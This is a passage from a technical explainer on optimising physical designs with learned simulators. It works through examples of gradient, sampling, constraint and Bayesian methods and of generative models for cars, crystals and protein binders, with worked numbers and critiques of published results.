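1. Build the shape from x, run the model and calculate a score, such as the predicted drag.
2. Work backwards through the same calculation to find how the score changes with each variable.
3. Move every variable a little in the direction that improves the score.
4. Start again from the new design, and stop when the score no longer improves.

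Suppose the model predicts, for a tail raised by h millimetres,

m(h) = 0.300 − 0.0004h + 0.00001h²

The gradient is −0.0004 + 0.00002h. With a step size η of 20,000, the first three steps from h = 0 raise the tail by 8, 4.8 and 2.9 millimetres. The steps shrink as the curve flattens, and the tail height approaches 20 millimetres, where the predicted drag coefficient is 0.296. If η were 100,000, the search would jump between 0 and 40 millimetres forever. Common methods such as Adam avoid most of this problem by adjusting the step for each variable according to its recent gradients.

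The backward calculation in step 2 uses the chain rule. The effect of tail height on drag is the effect of height on the shape, times the effect of the shape on the pressure, times the effect of the pressure on the drag, added up over the surface. A neural network consists of simple operations with known derivatives, so software can automatically calculate the rates for all the variables in one backward pass. Most conventional simulators don't offer this. Engineers can instead change one variable at a time and rerun the simulator, but this takes d + 1 simulations for d variables. *Adjoint* solvers avoid the repetition by solving one extra set of equations, which somebody has to derive and program for each simulator.

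Gradient search goes downhill from where it starts, so it can stop in a shallow valley when there is a deeper one elsewhere. It also needs a slope to follow, which some design choices don't have. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, includes an airliner that can have two, three or four engines. There is no slope between two engines and three because no design lies between them.

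### Sampling and evolutionary search

Sampling methods need only the scores. In the *cross-entropy method*, the computer draws a group of designs from a bell curve, scores them, keeps the best few, fits a new bell curve to those and draws again. For the tail, it might draw 20 heights from a curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. If the best two are 17 and 23 millimetres, the next curve has a mean of 20 millimetres and a standard deviation of 3 millimetres.

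Evolutionary methods also keep a population of designs. They copy the better ones with random changes, and many also combine features of two parents. CMA-ES, a widely used version, learns from the successful designs which variables should change together. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate moves partly towards the best design it has reached and partly towards the best that any candidate has reached. All these methods can work directly with a conventional simulator, and many can be adapted to choices such as the number of engines.

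Random search works less well when a design has many variables. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of a random step's length lies along the gradient, which is 71% with two variables and 4% with 625. The computer can draw more designs to compensate, but each one requires another run of the model.

Sampling methods can also settle in a region of the design space that doesn't contain the best designs. One ShapeBench task is to maximise the ratio of lift to surface friction for an aircraft whose body and wing merge into one shape. The lift is fixed at each of the five flight conditions, so this is almost the same as minimising friction. From random starts, three of the optimisers reached a ratio of about 46. When Fazliani and colleagues set the same three to minimise friction, they found designs with a ratio of about 48. All three stayed in this better region when they started the first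 task from those designs, so they could search the region but had failed to find it from random starts.

### Designing with learned simulators in 2022

By 2022, graph networks could predict the motion of water and air well, but it was unclear whether engineers could design with them, because a simulation may have hundreds of time steps and the gradient has to pass back through every one. Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on three families of design tasks in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022). They trained each network to predict physics and did not retrain it for design. Except where noted below, they scored the finished designs by running them in the conventional simulator that had supplied the training data.

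The first family of tasks was to design two-dimensional tools for guiding water. In one task, a chain of straight segments had to bend into a cup. In another it had to form a ramp, and in a third a grid of rotating bars had to funnel the water to a target. The standard versions had 16 to 36 variables. The network had learned from 1,000 simulations of water falling on one to four straight lines, so a curved cup was far outside its training range. Gradient search still produced working designs, which scored 16% to 119% higher than those from the cross-entropy method with the same network, and 4% to 38% higher than those from the same method with the conventional simulator. The approximate model with gradients was therefore more useful here than the conventional simulator without them, even though the cross-entropy method used 20 simulations per step and gradient search used one.

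Allen and colleagues suggest that the network worked on unfamiliar shapes because it had learned how water collides with a nearby surface, which is much the same for a line and a cup. This is plausible for splashing water, but drag is harder to predict for unfamiliar shapes because a change at the nose of a car can alter the flow at the tail.

In the second family, water fell from a pipe onto a landscape that had to steer it in a given direction or divide it between two or three pools. The landscape was a 25 by 25 grid of heights, or 625 variables. One gradient calculation took about as long as three ordinary simulations, whereas estimating the gradient by changing the heights one at a time would have taken 626 simulations. The cross-entropy method failed on these tasks, with scores 30 to 85 times lower than gradient search. It did about as well as gradient search only when the researchers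 described the landscape with very few control points and interpolated between them.

The way the design was described also affected the search for water tools. At first, each joint angle was relative to the previous segment, so turning one joint swung the rest of the tool. When the researchers made every segment's angle independent, the scores from sampling fell sharply, while those from gradient search hardly changed. But gradient search sometimes failed when the tool could also move sideways, because the tool drifted out of the water's path. Small movements there made no difference to the score, so the gradient was zero and the search could not recover.

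The third family was a single airfoil task with 10 control points, where the goal was to minimise drag without changing lift. Searching with one network took 21 seconds and produced an airfoil with a drag coefficient of 0.01919. Averaging the gradients of five networks, each trained on a different part of the data, gave 0.01898 in 62 seconds. DAFoam, a specialised adjoint solver used for comparison, reached 0.01902 in 1,021 seconds.

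With the five networks, a general method came very close to the specialised solver, but it did not necessarily beat it. Allen and colleagues enforced the lift by subtracting 10 × (change in lift coefficient)² from the score. A change of 0.002 in the lift coefficient therefore lowers the score by 0.00004, which equals the difference in drag between the two airfoils.

The times are also not directly comparable, because the networks ran on a graphics processor and DAFoam ran on an eight-core workstation. The networks' 21 to 62 seconds also leave out the 10,000 simulations used to produce their training data. The networks took 200 optimisation steps, and DAFoam took about a tenth as many. DAFoam therefore needs far less computing in total to design one airfoil. The networks become worthwhile when engineers have many airfoils to design.

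For the water tools, longer simulations gave better designs up to about 225 time steps, after which the designs got worse. The networks also predicted slightly better results than the conventional simulator did, with the largest gap in the grid of bars. Part of that gap came from the conventional simulator, in which water sometimes stuck between the bars. The network had learned from simpler scenes where this did not happen, and its simulated water flowed more realistically.

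### Constraints

Without a minimum volume, a search for the lowest drag may shrink the car. The simplest way to enforce a limit is to throw away every design that breaks it. This can work with sampling, but if a gradient search starts from a forbidden design, rejecting that design doesn't indicate which changes would bring it within the limit.

A *penalty* provides that information by lowering the score in proportion to the violation. In one ShapeBench task, the optimiser maximises the ratio of lift to drag, C_L/C_D, for an airfoil that must also be thick enough to build. The score is

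C_L/C_D − 500 Σ vₖ

where vₖ is the fraction by which the design misses limit k. An airfoil that is 5% too thin loses 25 points. The best airfoils have a ratio of about 360, so missing a limit completely is never worth it, but a small violation can be if it raises the ratio enough. Penalties can also create valleys of their own. In a related airfoil task with 40 runs of a gradient method called L-BFGS-B, three ended at designs that broke the limits, with no slope leading out.

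Other methods handle the limits directly. *Sequential quadratic programming* approximates the score by a quadratic formula and each limit by a straight line, solves that easier problem, moves to its solution and repeats. Suppose the search ends with the volume exactly at its floor and no other limit in the way. Then

∇m(x) = λ∇V(x)

Any change that would lower the drag further also reduces the volume, and λ is the rate of the trade-off between them. If λ is 0.002 per litre, adding one litre of cabin volume raises the predicted drag coefficient by about 0.002.

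### CANTO: searching the CAD surface

By 2026, researchers were applying gradient search to three-dimensional bodies in detailed flow simulations. *CANTO* (Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a network that needs no mesh as input. Designers draw a body in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores it as smooth patches, and the network takes the numbers that define those patches. Most networks for car aerodynamics need a mesh or a cloud of points made from the patches.

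A curve in this format, known as NURBS, is a weighted average of control points Pᵢ:

C(u) = Σ Nᵢ(u) wᵢ Pᵢ / Σ Nᵢ(u) wᵢ

As u runs from 0 to 1, the point C(u) moves along the curve. The weight wᵢ sets how strongly the curve bends towards Pᵢ, and the functions Nᵢ determine which part of the curve each point affects. For example, the points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) with weights 1, 0.707 and 1 produce an exact quarter circle, which a mesh of flat facets could only approximate. Halfway along, the values of N are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the formula gives (0.707, 0.707), which lies on the circle of radius 1. A surface patch uses a grid of control points in the same way.

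CANTO turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a transformer combines the lists into a description of the whole body. The network then predicts pressure and friction at any point on the surface. All these steps have derivatives, so an optimizer can use the gradient, which gives how the drag changes with each dimension in the CAD model.

Leibovici and colleagues tested the search on the Ahmed body, a rounded block with a sloping rear that aerodynamicists use as a simple stand-in for a car. Its 13 patches depend on six variables: length, width, height, the rounding of the front, and the length and height of the rear slope. The network learned from 400 of the 500 simulations in a public set. Each simulation took about 48 hours. To calculate drag, the program evaluates the prediction at 13,312 points on the surface and adds up the forces.

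The task was to minimise drag with a lift coefficient of at most 0.05 and a volume of at least V₀. Sequential quadratic programming started from the simulated design with the lowest drag among those that met both limits, and it kept every variable within its range in the data. These choices make the search cautious, but it can still combine the variables in new ways, and it may miss a better design far from the start.

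The researchers then simulated the results with the same procedure that had produced the data, with about 22 million cells for each body.

| Minimum volume (litres) | Predicted drag | Simulated drag | Best drag in the data | Reduction in simulated drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or 80 | 0.1566 | 0.1586 | 0.1867 | 15.1% |
| 90 | 0.1649 | 0.1685 | 0.1867 | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0.1811 | 0.1817 | 0.2285 | 20.4% |
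| 110 | 0.2004 | 0.2026 | 0.2317 | 12.5% |
| 120 | 0.2196 | 0.2241 | 0.2589 | 13.4% |
| 130 | 0.2393 | 0.2371 | 0.2656 | 10.7% |
| 140 | 0.2586 | 0.2637 | 0.2971 | 11.2% |
| 150 | 0.2790 | 0.2840 | 0.2971 | 4.4% |

All the designs met the lift limit in the simulation and had 4.4% to 20.4% less drag than the best comparable design in the data. The predictions were within 2.2% of the simulated values. Seven of the eight distinct designs had more drag than predicted, as is usual after such a search. In most rows the errors were much smaller than the reductions in drag, but at 150 litres the simulated reduction was 0.013 and the error was 0.005.

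The size of the reduction depends partly on how sparse the data are. Between 90 and 100 litres, the best drag in the data jumps from 0.1867 to 0.2285, because the low-drag body that meets the 90-litre limit is too small for the 100-litre one. The optimised drag rises much less. The 20.4% reduction therefore reflects a gap in the data as well as a good search. At 140 and 150 litres, the optimised designs are compared with the same body, and the reduction falls from 11.2% to 4.4%.

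A real car would be a harder test than the Ahmed body, which doesn't need its surfaces divided. CAD surfaces often have pieces cut out of them, for example around a window, and the program must first divide these surfaces into complete patches. For a DrivAerML car, this takes about 2,800 seconds and turns 8,500 surfaces into 45,000 patches, while predicting the whole flow takes about 160 seconds. Leibovici and colleagues did not run a design search on the DrivAerML cars.

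### Trade-offs between goals

The CANTO results also show how to handle two conflicting goals. A design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the *Pareto front*. On the front, a body with more volume also has more drag. Engineers can trace the front by setting a floor for one goal, optimising the other and repeating with a new floor, as in the table. At floors of 70 and 80 litres, the search returned the same 84-litre body, so allowing a smaller car would not reduce drag.

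Another common method adds the goals together, for example by minimising m(x) − wV(x), where w is the value of a litre. It needs only one search for each w, but it can skip much of the front. Above 100 litres, each extra 10 litres adds about 0.02 to CANTO's predicted drag, so the front is almost a straight line. Raising w from slightly below 0.002 to slightly above it therefore moves the best body from near 100 litres to near 150, and the method would rarely find the bodies in between.

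Evolutionary search can approximate the whole front at once. NSGA-II, a standard method, ranks the population by dominance, prefers designs in thinly populated parts of the front when ranks are equal, and breeds the next generation from the designs it selects. Felten and colleagues ran it on neural network models of a power converter, a circuit with 5 switches, 4 diodes, 3 inductors and 6 capacitors. The goals concerned the converter's voltage gain and the ripple in its output. In all ten runs, the front the models predicted differed clearly from the one a circuit simulator gave for the same designs. The researchers attribute this mostly to the ripple, whose extreme values the models could not learn well. A front depends on every goal's model, so accurate predictions of the gain were not enough to make the front accurate.

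### Which optimiser works best?

ShapeBench compares optimisers on the same tasks, with the same number of model evaluations. The tasks include airfoils, a passenger car and an uncrewed combat aircraft. Besides the methods above, the comparison includes Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, and three methods built on large language models. In ShapeEvolve, the researchers' own entry, one language model proposes a shape based on pictures of earlier shapes and their airflow, and another writes a short program that searches similar shapes.

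No method did best on every task. Bayesian optimisation and particle swarms did best on the airliner and a delta wing but were among the worst on the combat aircraft, where the language-model methods did well. The other two language-model methods found no acceptable design in one airfoil task. Fazliani and colleagues found that, on average, the ranking of methods in one setting barely predicted the ranking in another. The average Spearman's correlation between rankings was 0.013, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

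That number probably makes the choice of optimiser look more important than it is. On the car task, the four optimisers that the researchers describe in detail reached almost the same drag, so their order depended on tiny differences. On an airfoil task, the first designs had lift-to-drag ratios ranging from 255 to 364. After the researchers refined each design with a gradient method, all four ended near 360, within 1.4% of each other, so the first optimiser only had to find a starting point from which the gradient method could reach a good design.

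The optimisers' own computing time differed far more. On the same airfoil task, a particle swarm took about 0.02 processor-hours for 1,000 evaluations, while Bayesian optimisation took between 1,000 and 7,500 processor-hours, nearly all of it for its own calculations. Using that much computing time makes no sense when the learned model takes about a millisecond to evaluate a design, but it could be reasonable if each evaluation were a two-day simulation and Bayesian optimisation needed fewer of them.

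### How far model and solver agree at the optimum

The airfoil tasks use NeuralFoil, a network trained on tens of millions of runs of XFOIL, a fast airfoil program, so the winning designs are easy to check against XFOIL itself. When the task was to minimise average drag across six levels of lift, the network and XFOIL agreed within 0.5% on the best designs from the top four methods, and both ranked them in the same order. When the task was to maximise the ratio of lift to drag, the network predicted about 360 and XFOIL gave about 327, which is 9% lower.

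The same network was therefore much more reliable for one goal than for the other. Fazliani and colleagues point out that dividing lift by drag amplifies errors, and that the search had moved to the edge of the region where NeuralFoil's confidence is high. The ratio dropped by about the same amount for all four designs, so their ranking did not change, but an engineer who relied on the predicted ratio would have promised too much. XFOIL is itself only a simplified calculation of the flow.

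The passenger car is the worst case. The optimisers could change 20 variables within fixed bounds, and the model's average error on ordinary test cars was about 2.4%. All four optimisers arrived at a drag coefficient of about 0.065, less than a quarter of that of the carmaker's current body, which is 0.300. Thirteen variables were at their bounds, and the rear of the car was almost touching the ground.

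The drag coefficient was low partly because the optimisers shrank the car. The task set no minimum volume, so they reduced the car to 80% of its original dimensions, which cut its frontal area to 64%, but the coefficient was still calculated with the original area. Correcting for this raises the coefficient to roughly 0.10, which is still implausibly low for a car. Nobody could check the design with the reference simulation, because the data came from commercial software under a restricted licence. The agreement of four optimisers on a design was no evidence that it was good, since they had all searched the same faulty model.

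Tightening the bounds did not help, and even more variables ended up at their limits. The search for a merged-wing aircraft went much the same way when Fazliani and colleagues replaced surface friction with an estimate of total drag. It produced a stubby aircraft with a drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the reference design. When they required a longer, narrower wing, the search moved to another corner of the permitted range, and the predicted drag coefficient rose to between 0.006 and 0.007, which was still far too low.

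## Generating designs directly for a wanted performance

The optimisers that shrank the passenger car had no information about which combinations of variables look like a real car. A *generative model* learns from existing designs what designs of that kind look like and produces new ones that resemble them. Engineers can also steer it towards a wanted drag, which makes it a tool for inverse design.

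### Combining realism with performance

Let p(x) be the probability of meeting design x among existing designs. Ordinary car bodies have a high p(x), and the shrunken car that almost touched the ground has a p(x) near zero. Engineers want samples from p(x | y), the probability of design x among the designs that have performance y. The probability that a design is x and also has performance y can be calculated in either order:

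p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Dividing by p(y) gives

p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y)

Since p(y) is the same for every design, it has no effect on which designs come up more often. The *prior*, p(x), favours realistic designs, and the performance model, p(y | x), favours designs that are likely to reach y. If the learned model m(x) has a typical error of σ, a common choice for the performance model is a bell curve:

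p(y | x) ∝ exp(−(y − m(x))² / 2σ²)

Suppose the cars in the data have tails raised by 10 millimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 5. For a tail raised by h millimetres, the performance model predicts a drag coefficient of 0.300 − 0.0004h, with a typical error of 0.002. The engineers want 0.290. The model predicts that value at 25 millimetres, three standard deviations above the average car. The probability it gives to 0.290 forms a bell curve around that height, with a standard deviation of 0.002 / 0.0004 = 5 millimetres. This is as wide as the bell curve of the data, so the product of the two curves peaks halfway between them, at 17.5 millimetres, where the predicted drag coefficient is 0.293. The sampled designs achieve only part of the wanted reduction, but they stay closer to the cars in the data.

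Kim and colleagues describe gradient search as the special case that leaves out the prior. Keeping the prior separate also helps when performance data are scarce, because it can be trained without them. A carmaker can train it on every car body it has ever drawn, including those that were never simulated.

### Many designs with the same performance

Training a network to take in the wanted drag and return a body often fails because very different bodies can have the same drag.

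Suppose that rear slopes of 20 and 40 degrees give the same drag, while a slope of 30 degrees gives much more. (The drag of the Ahmed body does peak at about 30 degrees.) If the data contain both slopes equally often, a network that returns slope a for that drag has a total squared error, over one body of each kind, of

(a − 20)² + (a − 40)²

The total is 400 for either correct answer and 200 for a = 30. Training therefore pushes the network towards 30 degrees, the worst of the three slopes. In general, the answer with the smallest squared error is the average of the designs that give the same performance. That average is useful only if the designs in between also work.

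A generator G avoids this by taking random numbers z as input along with the target performance y. It outputs a design x = G(z, y), so different random numbers give different designs for the same target. Kim and colleagues describe one version in which a second network learns to tell real pairs of design and performance from generated ones, and G trains until the two kinds of pairs are hard to tell apart. The program can then adjust z until a separate performance model predicts that the generated design will achieve y.

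Recipes for making a material have the same problem. *DiffSyn* (Pan, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator on more than 23,000 recipes for crystals such as zeolites, porous minerals used as catalysts. According to Lab Manager, the generator returns several recipes for one structure, each with its own temperature, duration and proportions of ingredients. The team used its suggestions to make a new zeolite with better thermal stability.

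### Steering a diffusion model

The most common generators for physical designs are now *diffusion models*. During training, the program takes a design from the data, adds random noise with a standard deviation of n to every variable, and trains a network to recover the original. Let D(x) be the network's estimate of the clean design behind the noisy design x. The *score*,

s(x) = (D(x) − x) / n²

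points in the direction in which designs become more common, and it equals the gradient of log p(x) at that noise level. To generate a design for performance y, the program takes five steps:

1. Set every variable to random noise.
2. Calculate the score s(x).
3. Calculate g(x) = ∇ log p(y | x), the direction in which the wanted performance becomes more likely.
4. Move x a little along s(x) + ωg(x), add a small amount of fresh noise, and lower n.
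5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Adding s and g follows from the formula for p(x | y): taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of log p(y) is zero because y is fixed. With the bell curve above,

g(x) = (y − m(x)) ∇m(x) / σ²

so the pull disappears once the predicted drag equals the wanted one. A plain search for the lowest drag has no such stopping point. The performance model has to work on noisy designs too, so engineers usually train it on noisy copies of the data.

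Training minimises the network's squared error, so its estimate D(x) is an average. At the start, when the noise hides almost everything, that average covers very different bodies. But the program moves the sample only slightly towards this average before estimating again. Random differences soon bring the sample closer to one kind of body, and later estimates average only over bodies of that kind.

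The number ω sets the strength of the guidance. In the tail example, the two pulls balance at 17.5 millimetres for ω = 1 and at 22 millimetres for ω = 4, where the predicted drag coefficient is 0.291. Stronger guidance brings the design closer to the target but further from the data.

*Classifier-free guidance* works without a separate performance model. The network learns to remove noise both with and without y as an extra input, and the program combines the two scores:

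(1 + ω) s(x, y) − ω s(x)

If the score is 1 without the target and 3 with it, ω = 1 gives 5, which exaggerates the effect of the target. The difference s(x, y) − s(x) equals ∇ log p(y | x) by the formula for p(x | y), so the network still contains a hidden performance model. Kim and colleagues note that engineers use a separate predictor less often, probably because it takes extra training and the generator may exploit its errors. But a hidden model learned from the same data can also be wrong.

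### Searching the compressed space of an autoencoder

An *autoencoder* has an encoder, which compresses a design x into a short list of numbers z, called its code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the design from z. In the variational version, training also keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard bell curve, so that nearby codes decode to similar shapes. Engineers can then search over z instead of x, and most changes to z will still produce something like a car.

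In *TripOptimizer*, Vatani, Elrefaie and colleagues (2025) at Audi and MIT built such a system using the 8,000 cars in DrivAerNet++. The encoder turns 50,000 points on a car's surface into a code. From that code, the decoder predicts whether a point in space lies inside the body, and another network predicts the drag. On about 400 test cars, the predicted drag was off by about 1.5% on average. Because the system needs only points, it can take in a surface with holes, which many conventional tools can't use until it is repaired.

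Changing z directly can produce a code unlike that of any car in the data, which may decode to an incoherent shape. To avoid this, Vatani and colleagues kept the original car as the input and adjusted the encoder's last three layers over 100 steps, until the predicted drag approached a target 10% below the original. They then simulated the original and modified cars, using more than 150 million cells for each.

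For a fastback, the predicted drag coefficient fell from 0.289 to 0.258, and the simulated one fell from 0.280 to 0.249. The simulated reduction is 11.1%, although the paper gives 11.8%. For an estate car, the predicted coefficient fell from 0.249 to 0.228, and the simulated one fell from 0.261 to 0.236, or 9.6%. Both reductions were at least as large in the simulation as in the prediction, so these cars show no sign of model exploitation.

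However, two cars and a modest target are an easy test. The predicted drag and the decoded shape both depend only on z, so adjusting the encoder is an indirect way of changing z, with no guarantee that z ends up near the codes of real cars. Vatani and colleagues have not yet compared this method with changing z directly. The search objective also included only drag, with no term to protect the cabin volume.

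### MatterGen: from 32,768 crystals to one sample

Cars are slow to build, so the best laboratory evidence about generators comes from materials and proteins. Separating the prior from the performance model is especially useful in materials science. In *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, Song, Pang and Cheng (2026) collected 14.6 million crystal structures from 55 databases. Only about 0.2% had a recorded bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Steel has a bulk modulus of about 160 gigapascals (GPa), and diamond about 440 GPa.

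*MatterGen* (2023) introduced a diffusion model that generates the types of atoms in a crystal, their positions and the shape of the repeating cell. Microsoft trained it on about 608,000 stable materials, then added small modules called *adapters* and trained them on the much smaller set of crystals with known properties. *Property-Guided Diffusion for Inverse Design of Crystalline Materials* (2026) combines adapters with classifier-free guidance to steer several properties at once.

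For a laboratory test, the MatterGen team generated crystals for four target values of the bulk modulus, from 50 to 200 GPa, and filtered them in stages.

| Stage | Crystals left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 32,768 |
| Contain oxygen, which makes synthesis easier | 7,919 |
| Stable or nearly so, according to a learned model | 2,196 |
| No duplicates or matches in the reference data | 551 |
| No unstable vibrations, according to the learned model | 119 |
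| Stable or nearly so in a quantum-mechanical simulation | 75 |
| Chosen by experts for synthesis | 4 |
| Made, according to the team | 1 |

Two of the three failed attempts produced powders with no visible peaks in X-ray measurements, and the third seems to have produced a known oxide instead. The successful attempt produced a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, generated to have a bulk modulus of 200 GPa. Microsoft gives the measured value as 169 GPa, the highest of four readings that averaged 158 GPa. The team chose the highest because loosely packed spots in the sample lower the reading.

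In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) disputes that the material is new or has the predicted composition. Tantalum and chromium share the same crystal sites at random, as they do in a compound that chemists first described in 1971. That compound is in the reference data the team used to check for novelty, and the training data contain versions of it with the atoms in a fixed order. The original X-ray analysis also assumed that the atoms do not vibrate. With realistic vibrations, Juelsholt found 43% tantalum and 57% chromium on the shared sites, instead of one third and two thirds. Juelsholt concedes that these figures may be off too, because the team did not fully describe its instrument. The older compound is also stiffer, at 181 GPa.

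Even by the team's own count, three of the four attempts failed, although all four crystals had passed every computed test. The review *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) calls current practice "generate-then-hope" and recommends scoring candidates by how likely it is that they can be made.

*Structural constraint integration in a generative model* (2026) describes another generator, SCIGEN, which forces the atoms into patterns such as honeycombs that physicists associate with unusual magnetism. It generated ten million compounds. The researchers refined the structures of some of these further, and a neural network classified 41% of the refined ones as magnetically ordered. They made and measured two compounds, and neither was magnetically ordered. Two samples are too few to refute the 41% figure, because even if it were correct, both would lack magnetic order about a third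 of the time.

### Proteins that bind to a target

Designs from protein generators have done better in laboratory tests, and laboratories can test many more of them. The usual task is to design a *binder*, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a virus. BoltzGen, a diffusion model from MIT, generates all the atoms of a binder, and users can specify where on the target the binder should attach.

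*BoltzGen* reports tests on five well-studied targets. The researchers generated 60,000 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, for each of four targets and 30,000 for the fifth. They tested at most 15 per target in the laboratory, or at most 75 of the 270,000 candidates, and found strong binders for four of the five targets. They generated the same numbers of another type of small protein, tested 20 per target and again found strong binders for four.

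MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes a harder test on nine targets that had no known binders and little resemblance to any protein with a known bound structure. The team tested 15 or fewer nanobodies per target and found strong binders for six of the nine. This is good evidence that the generator can handle unfamiliar targets, but the software also ranks the candidates, so the result depends on both the generator and the ranking.

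A method can succeed on four targets out of five even when most of its designs fail, because a target counts as a success if at least one design binds to it. If each design had a 10% chance of binding, testing 15 per target would produce at least one binder 79% of the time. *Latent-X* (2025) reports the share of tested designs that bind, which was above 90% on every benchmark target for small ring-shaped molecules. The "success rate" in *ProtDBench* (2026), a comparison of generators, counts designs that pass a check by a structure-prediction program, with no laboratory test.

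NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* uses a structure predictor to steer generation. The program keeps several half-finished designs, completes a copy of each, scores the copies, drops the designs whose copies score worst and branches from the rest. The score includes the predictor's confidence in how the binder and target fit together. In a laboratory screen of 1,015,870 designed sequences against 127 targets, the system's designs bound 115 of their intended targets. For 92 targets, at least one of these binders attached to no other target in the panel. But every target also bound at least one design made for a different target. Confidence in the fit with one target does not measure whether the binder will also attach to others, so better steering by that score would not necessarily prevent unintended binding.

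### Can a generator still exploit the model?

The prior makes absurd cars unlikely by keeping the samples realistic. Supporters of generators argue that this prevents model exploitation, but the prediction for a realistic car can also be wrong. Suppose body A has a true and predicted drag coefficient of 0.290, while body B has a true coefficient of 0.300 and a predicted one of 0.280. Engineers ask for 0.280, with σ = 0.005. If both bodies are equally common in the data, the generator returns B about seven times as often as A, although B has more drag.

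A prior that makes B ten times rarer than A reduces B's share of the two to 42%. Counting the performance model twice, as stronger guidance roughly does, raises that share to 85%. The prior therefore helps only if the designs whose performance the model overestimates are rare under the prior and the guidance is weak enough.

The prior is also a learned model with errors of its own, as the broken outlines from Felten and colleagues' airfoil network showed.

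Designs become less reliable when engineers ask for better performance than any in the data. If the engineers in the tail example want a drag coefficient of 0.270, the performance model alone gives a peak at a tail raised by 75 millimetres, and combining it with the prior moves the peak to 42.5 millimetres. That is 6.5 standard deviations above the average car, where no data support either the prior or the predicted drag of 0.283. A network that takes y as an input has not been trained on such a value, so its output is a guess. Kim and colleagues describe a more cautious method, which is to ask only for the best performance already in the data.

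Generators can miss ordinary targets too. *MatterGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that generated crystals for a given band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Their simulated band gaps were off by just over 30% on average for targets of 2, 3 and 4 electronvolts, and by about 50% for 1 electronvolt.

Song and colleagues set MatterGen's target to a bulk modulus of 400 GPa, near the upper limit of known materials. They compared the crystals it generated with 13.5 million known ones that had no recorded bulk modulus. They ranked the crystals in each group with the same learned model, then checked nearly all of the top 100 in each with a quantum-mechanical simulation. To pass, a crystal had to be mechanically stable and have a bulk modulus of at least 250 GPa, well below the target.

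| | MatterGen | Known crystals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 98 | 94 |
| Passed | 98 | 55 |
| Highest bulk modulus among those that passed (GPa) | 401 | 440 |

In this test, the generator protected against the ranking model's errors. When a faster learned simulator checked the full list of 100 known crystals, 45 failed, and 43 of those belonged to four families with conflicting or poorly confirmed training data. Ranking millions of crystals had brought these errors to the top of the list. None of MatterGen's 98 crystals failed, but they were much alike. All of them contained osmium, and they covered only five combinations of elements. The best one only just reached the requested value.

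Microsoft's *MatterGen* announcement had reported a clearer advantage for the generator, with more than 100 new structures above 400 GPa against about 40 from screening. Microsoft had screened only the crystals in MatterGen's training data, a far smaller pool than Song's. That helps explain why screening did better in the later test, but not why MatterGen's crystals barely reached 400 GPa there.

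Staying close to the data also limits how new the designs can be. Song and colleagues found that about two thirds of the structures from three MatterGen runs had a chemical composition already on record. But a common novelty test, which looks for an identical structure in one large database, rated at least 97.9% of every set they examined as new, including one made by random enumeration. Their strictest test rejected between 55% and 100% of each set. That test is deliberately harsh, because it also rejects a crystal with new elements if its proportions and symmetry match those of a known one.

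## Measuring again during the search

The searches and generators described so far worked with a finished model, so its errors stayed in place however long the computer searched. In online design, engineers correct the model as they search, in a cycle of four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the results so far.
2. Choose the next design to evaluate.
3. Run the reference evaluation on it.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

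*Bayesian optimisation* is the most common form of this cycle. Its model, usually a Gaussian process, gives every design a mean m and a standard deviation s. A formula called an *acquisition function* combines the two into a score, and the design with the best score goes to the simulator or the laboratory.

One result can correct the model over a whole region. Suppose a neural network predicts a drag coefficient of 0.287 for a body, and CFD gives 0.293. Engineers can keep the network and fit a Gaussian process to its errors. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes this method, in which an approximate model supplies the broad trend and the Gaussian process supplies the deviations. The prediction for this body rises by 0.006. If the errors stay similar over about 20 millimetres of tail height, the prediction rises by 0.0053 for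 a tail 10 millimetres higher and by less than 0.0001 for one 60 millimetres higher. After this one simulation, the search turns away from the false valley, where the network predicted too little drag, but a false valley elsewhere remains until someone simulates a design there.

### Expected improvement

The best-known acquisition function is *expected improvement*. For a quantity that engineers want to lower, it is

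EI = (f* − m) P(z) + s p(z), with z = (f* − m) / s

where f* is the lowest drag coefficient measured so far, and m and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation for the candidate. P(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and p(z) is the height of that curve at z. The result is the average amount by which the candidate would beat f*, counting every failure to beat it as zero.

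Suppose the best drag coefficient so far is 0.290 and there are two candidates.

| | Mean m | Standard deviation s | z | Chance of beating 0.290 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.288 | 0.001 | 2 | 98% | 0.0020 |
| B | 0.292 | 0.008 | −0.25 | 40% | 0.0023 |

The engineers simulate B first, although the model predicts that it is worse than the best existing body. B probably won't beat 0.290, but if it does, the average improvement is almost 0.006. If CFD gives 0.299 for B, the predictions for similar bodies rise, their error bars shrink, and the engineers simulate A next.

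The choice depends heavily on the error bar. If s for B were 0.002, its expected improvement would be only 0.0002, and A would go first. Inaccurate error bars therefore waste simulations even when the model's mean predictions are good.

*Confidence-bound* rules are simpler. They choose the design with the lowest value of

m − κs

where κ sets how much weight uncertainty receives. With κ = 2, the values are 0.286 for A and 0.276 for B, so B goes first. With κ = 0.5, they are 0.2875 and 0.288, and A does. Another method, *Thompson sampling*, draws one plausible curve at random from the Gaussian process and evaluates the design at its lowest point.

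### A search for dimples that reduce drag

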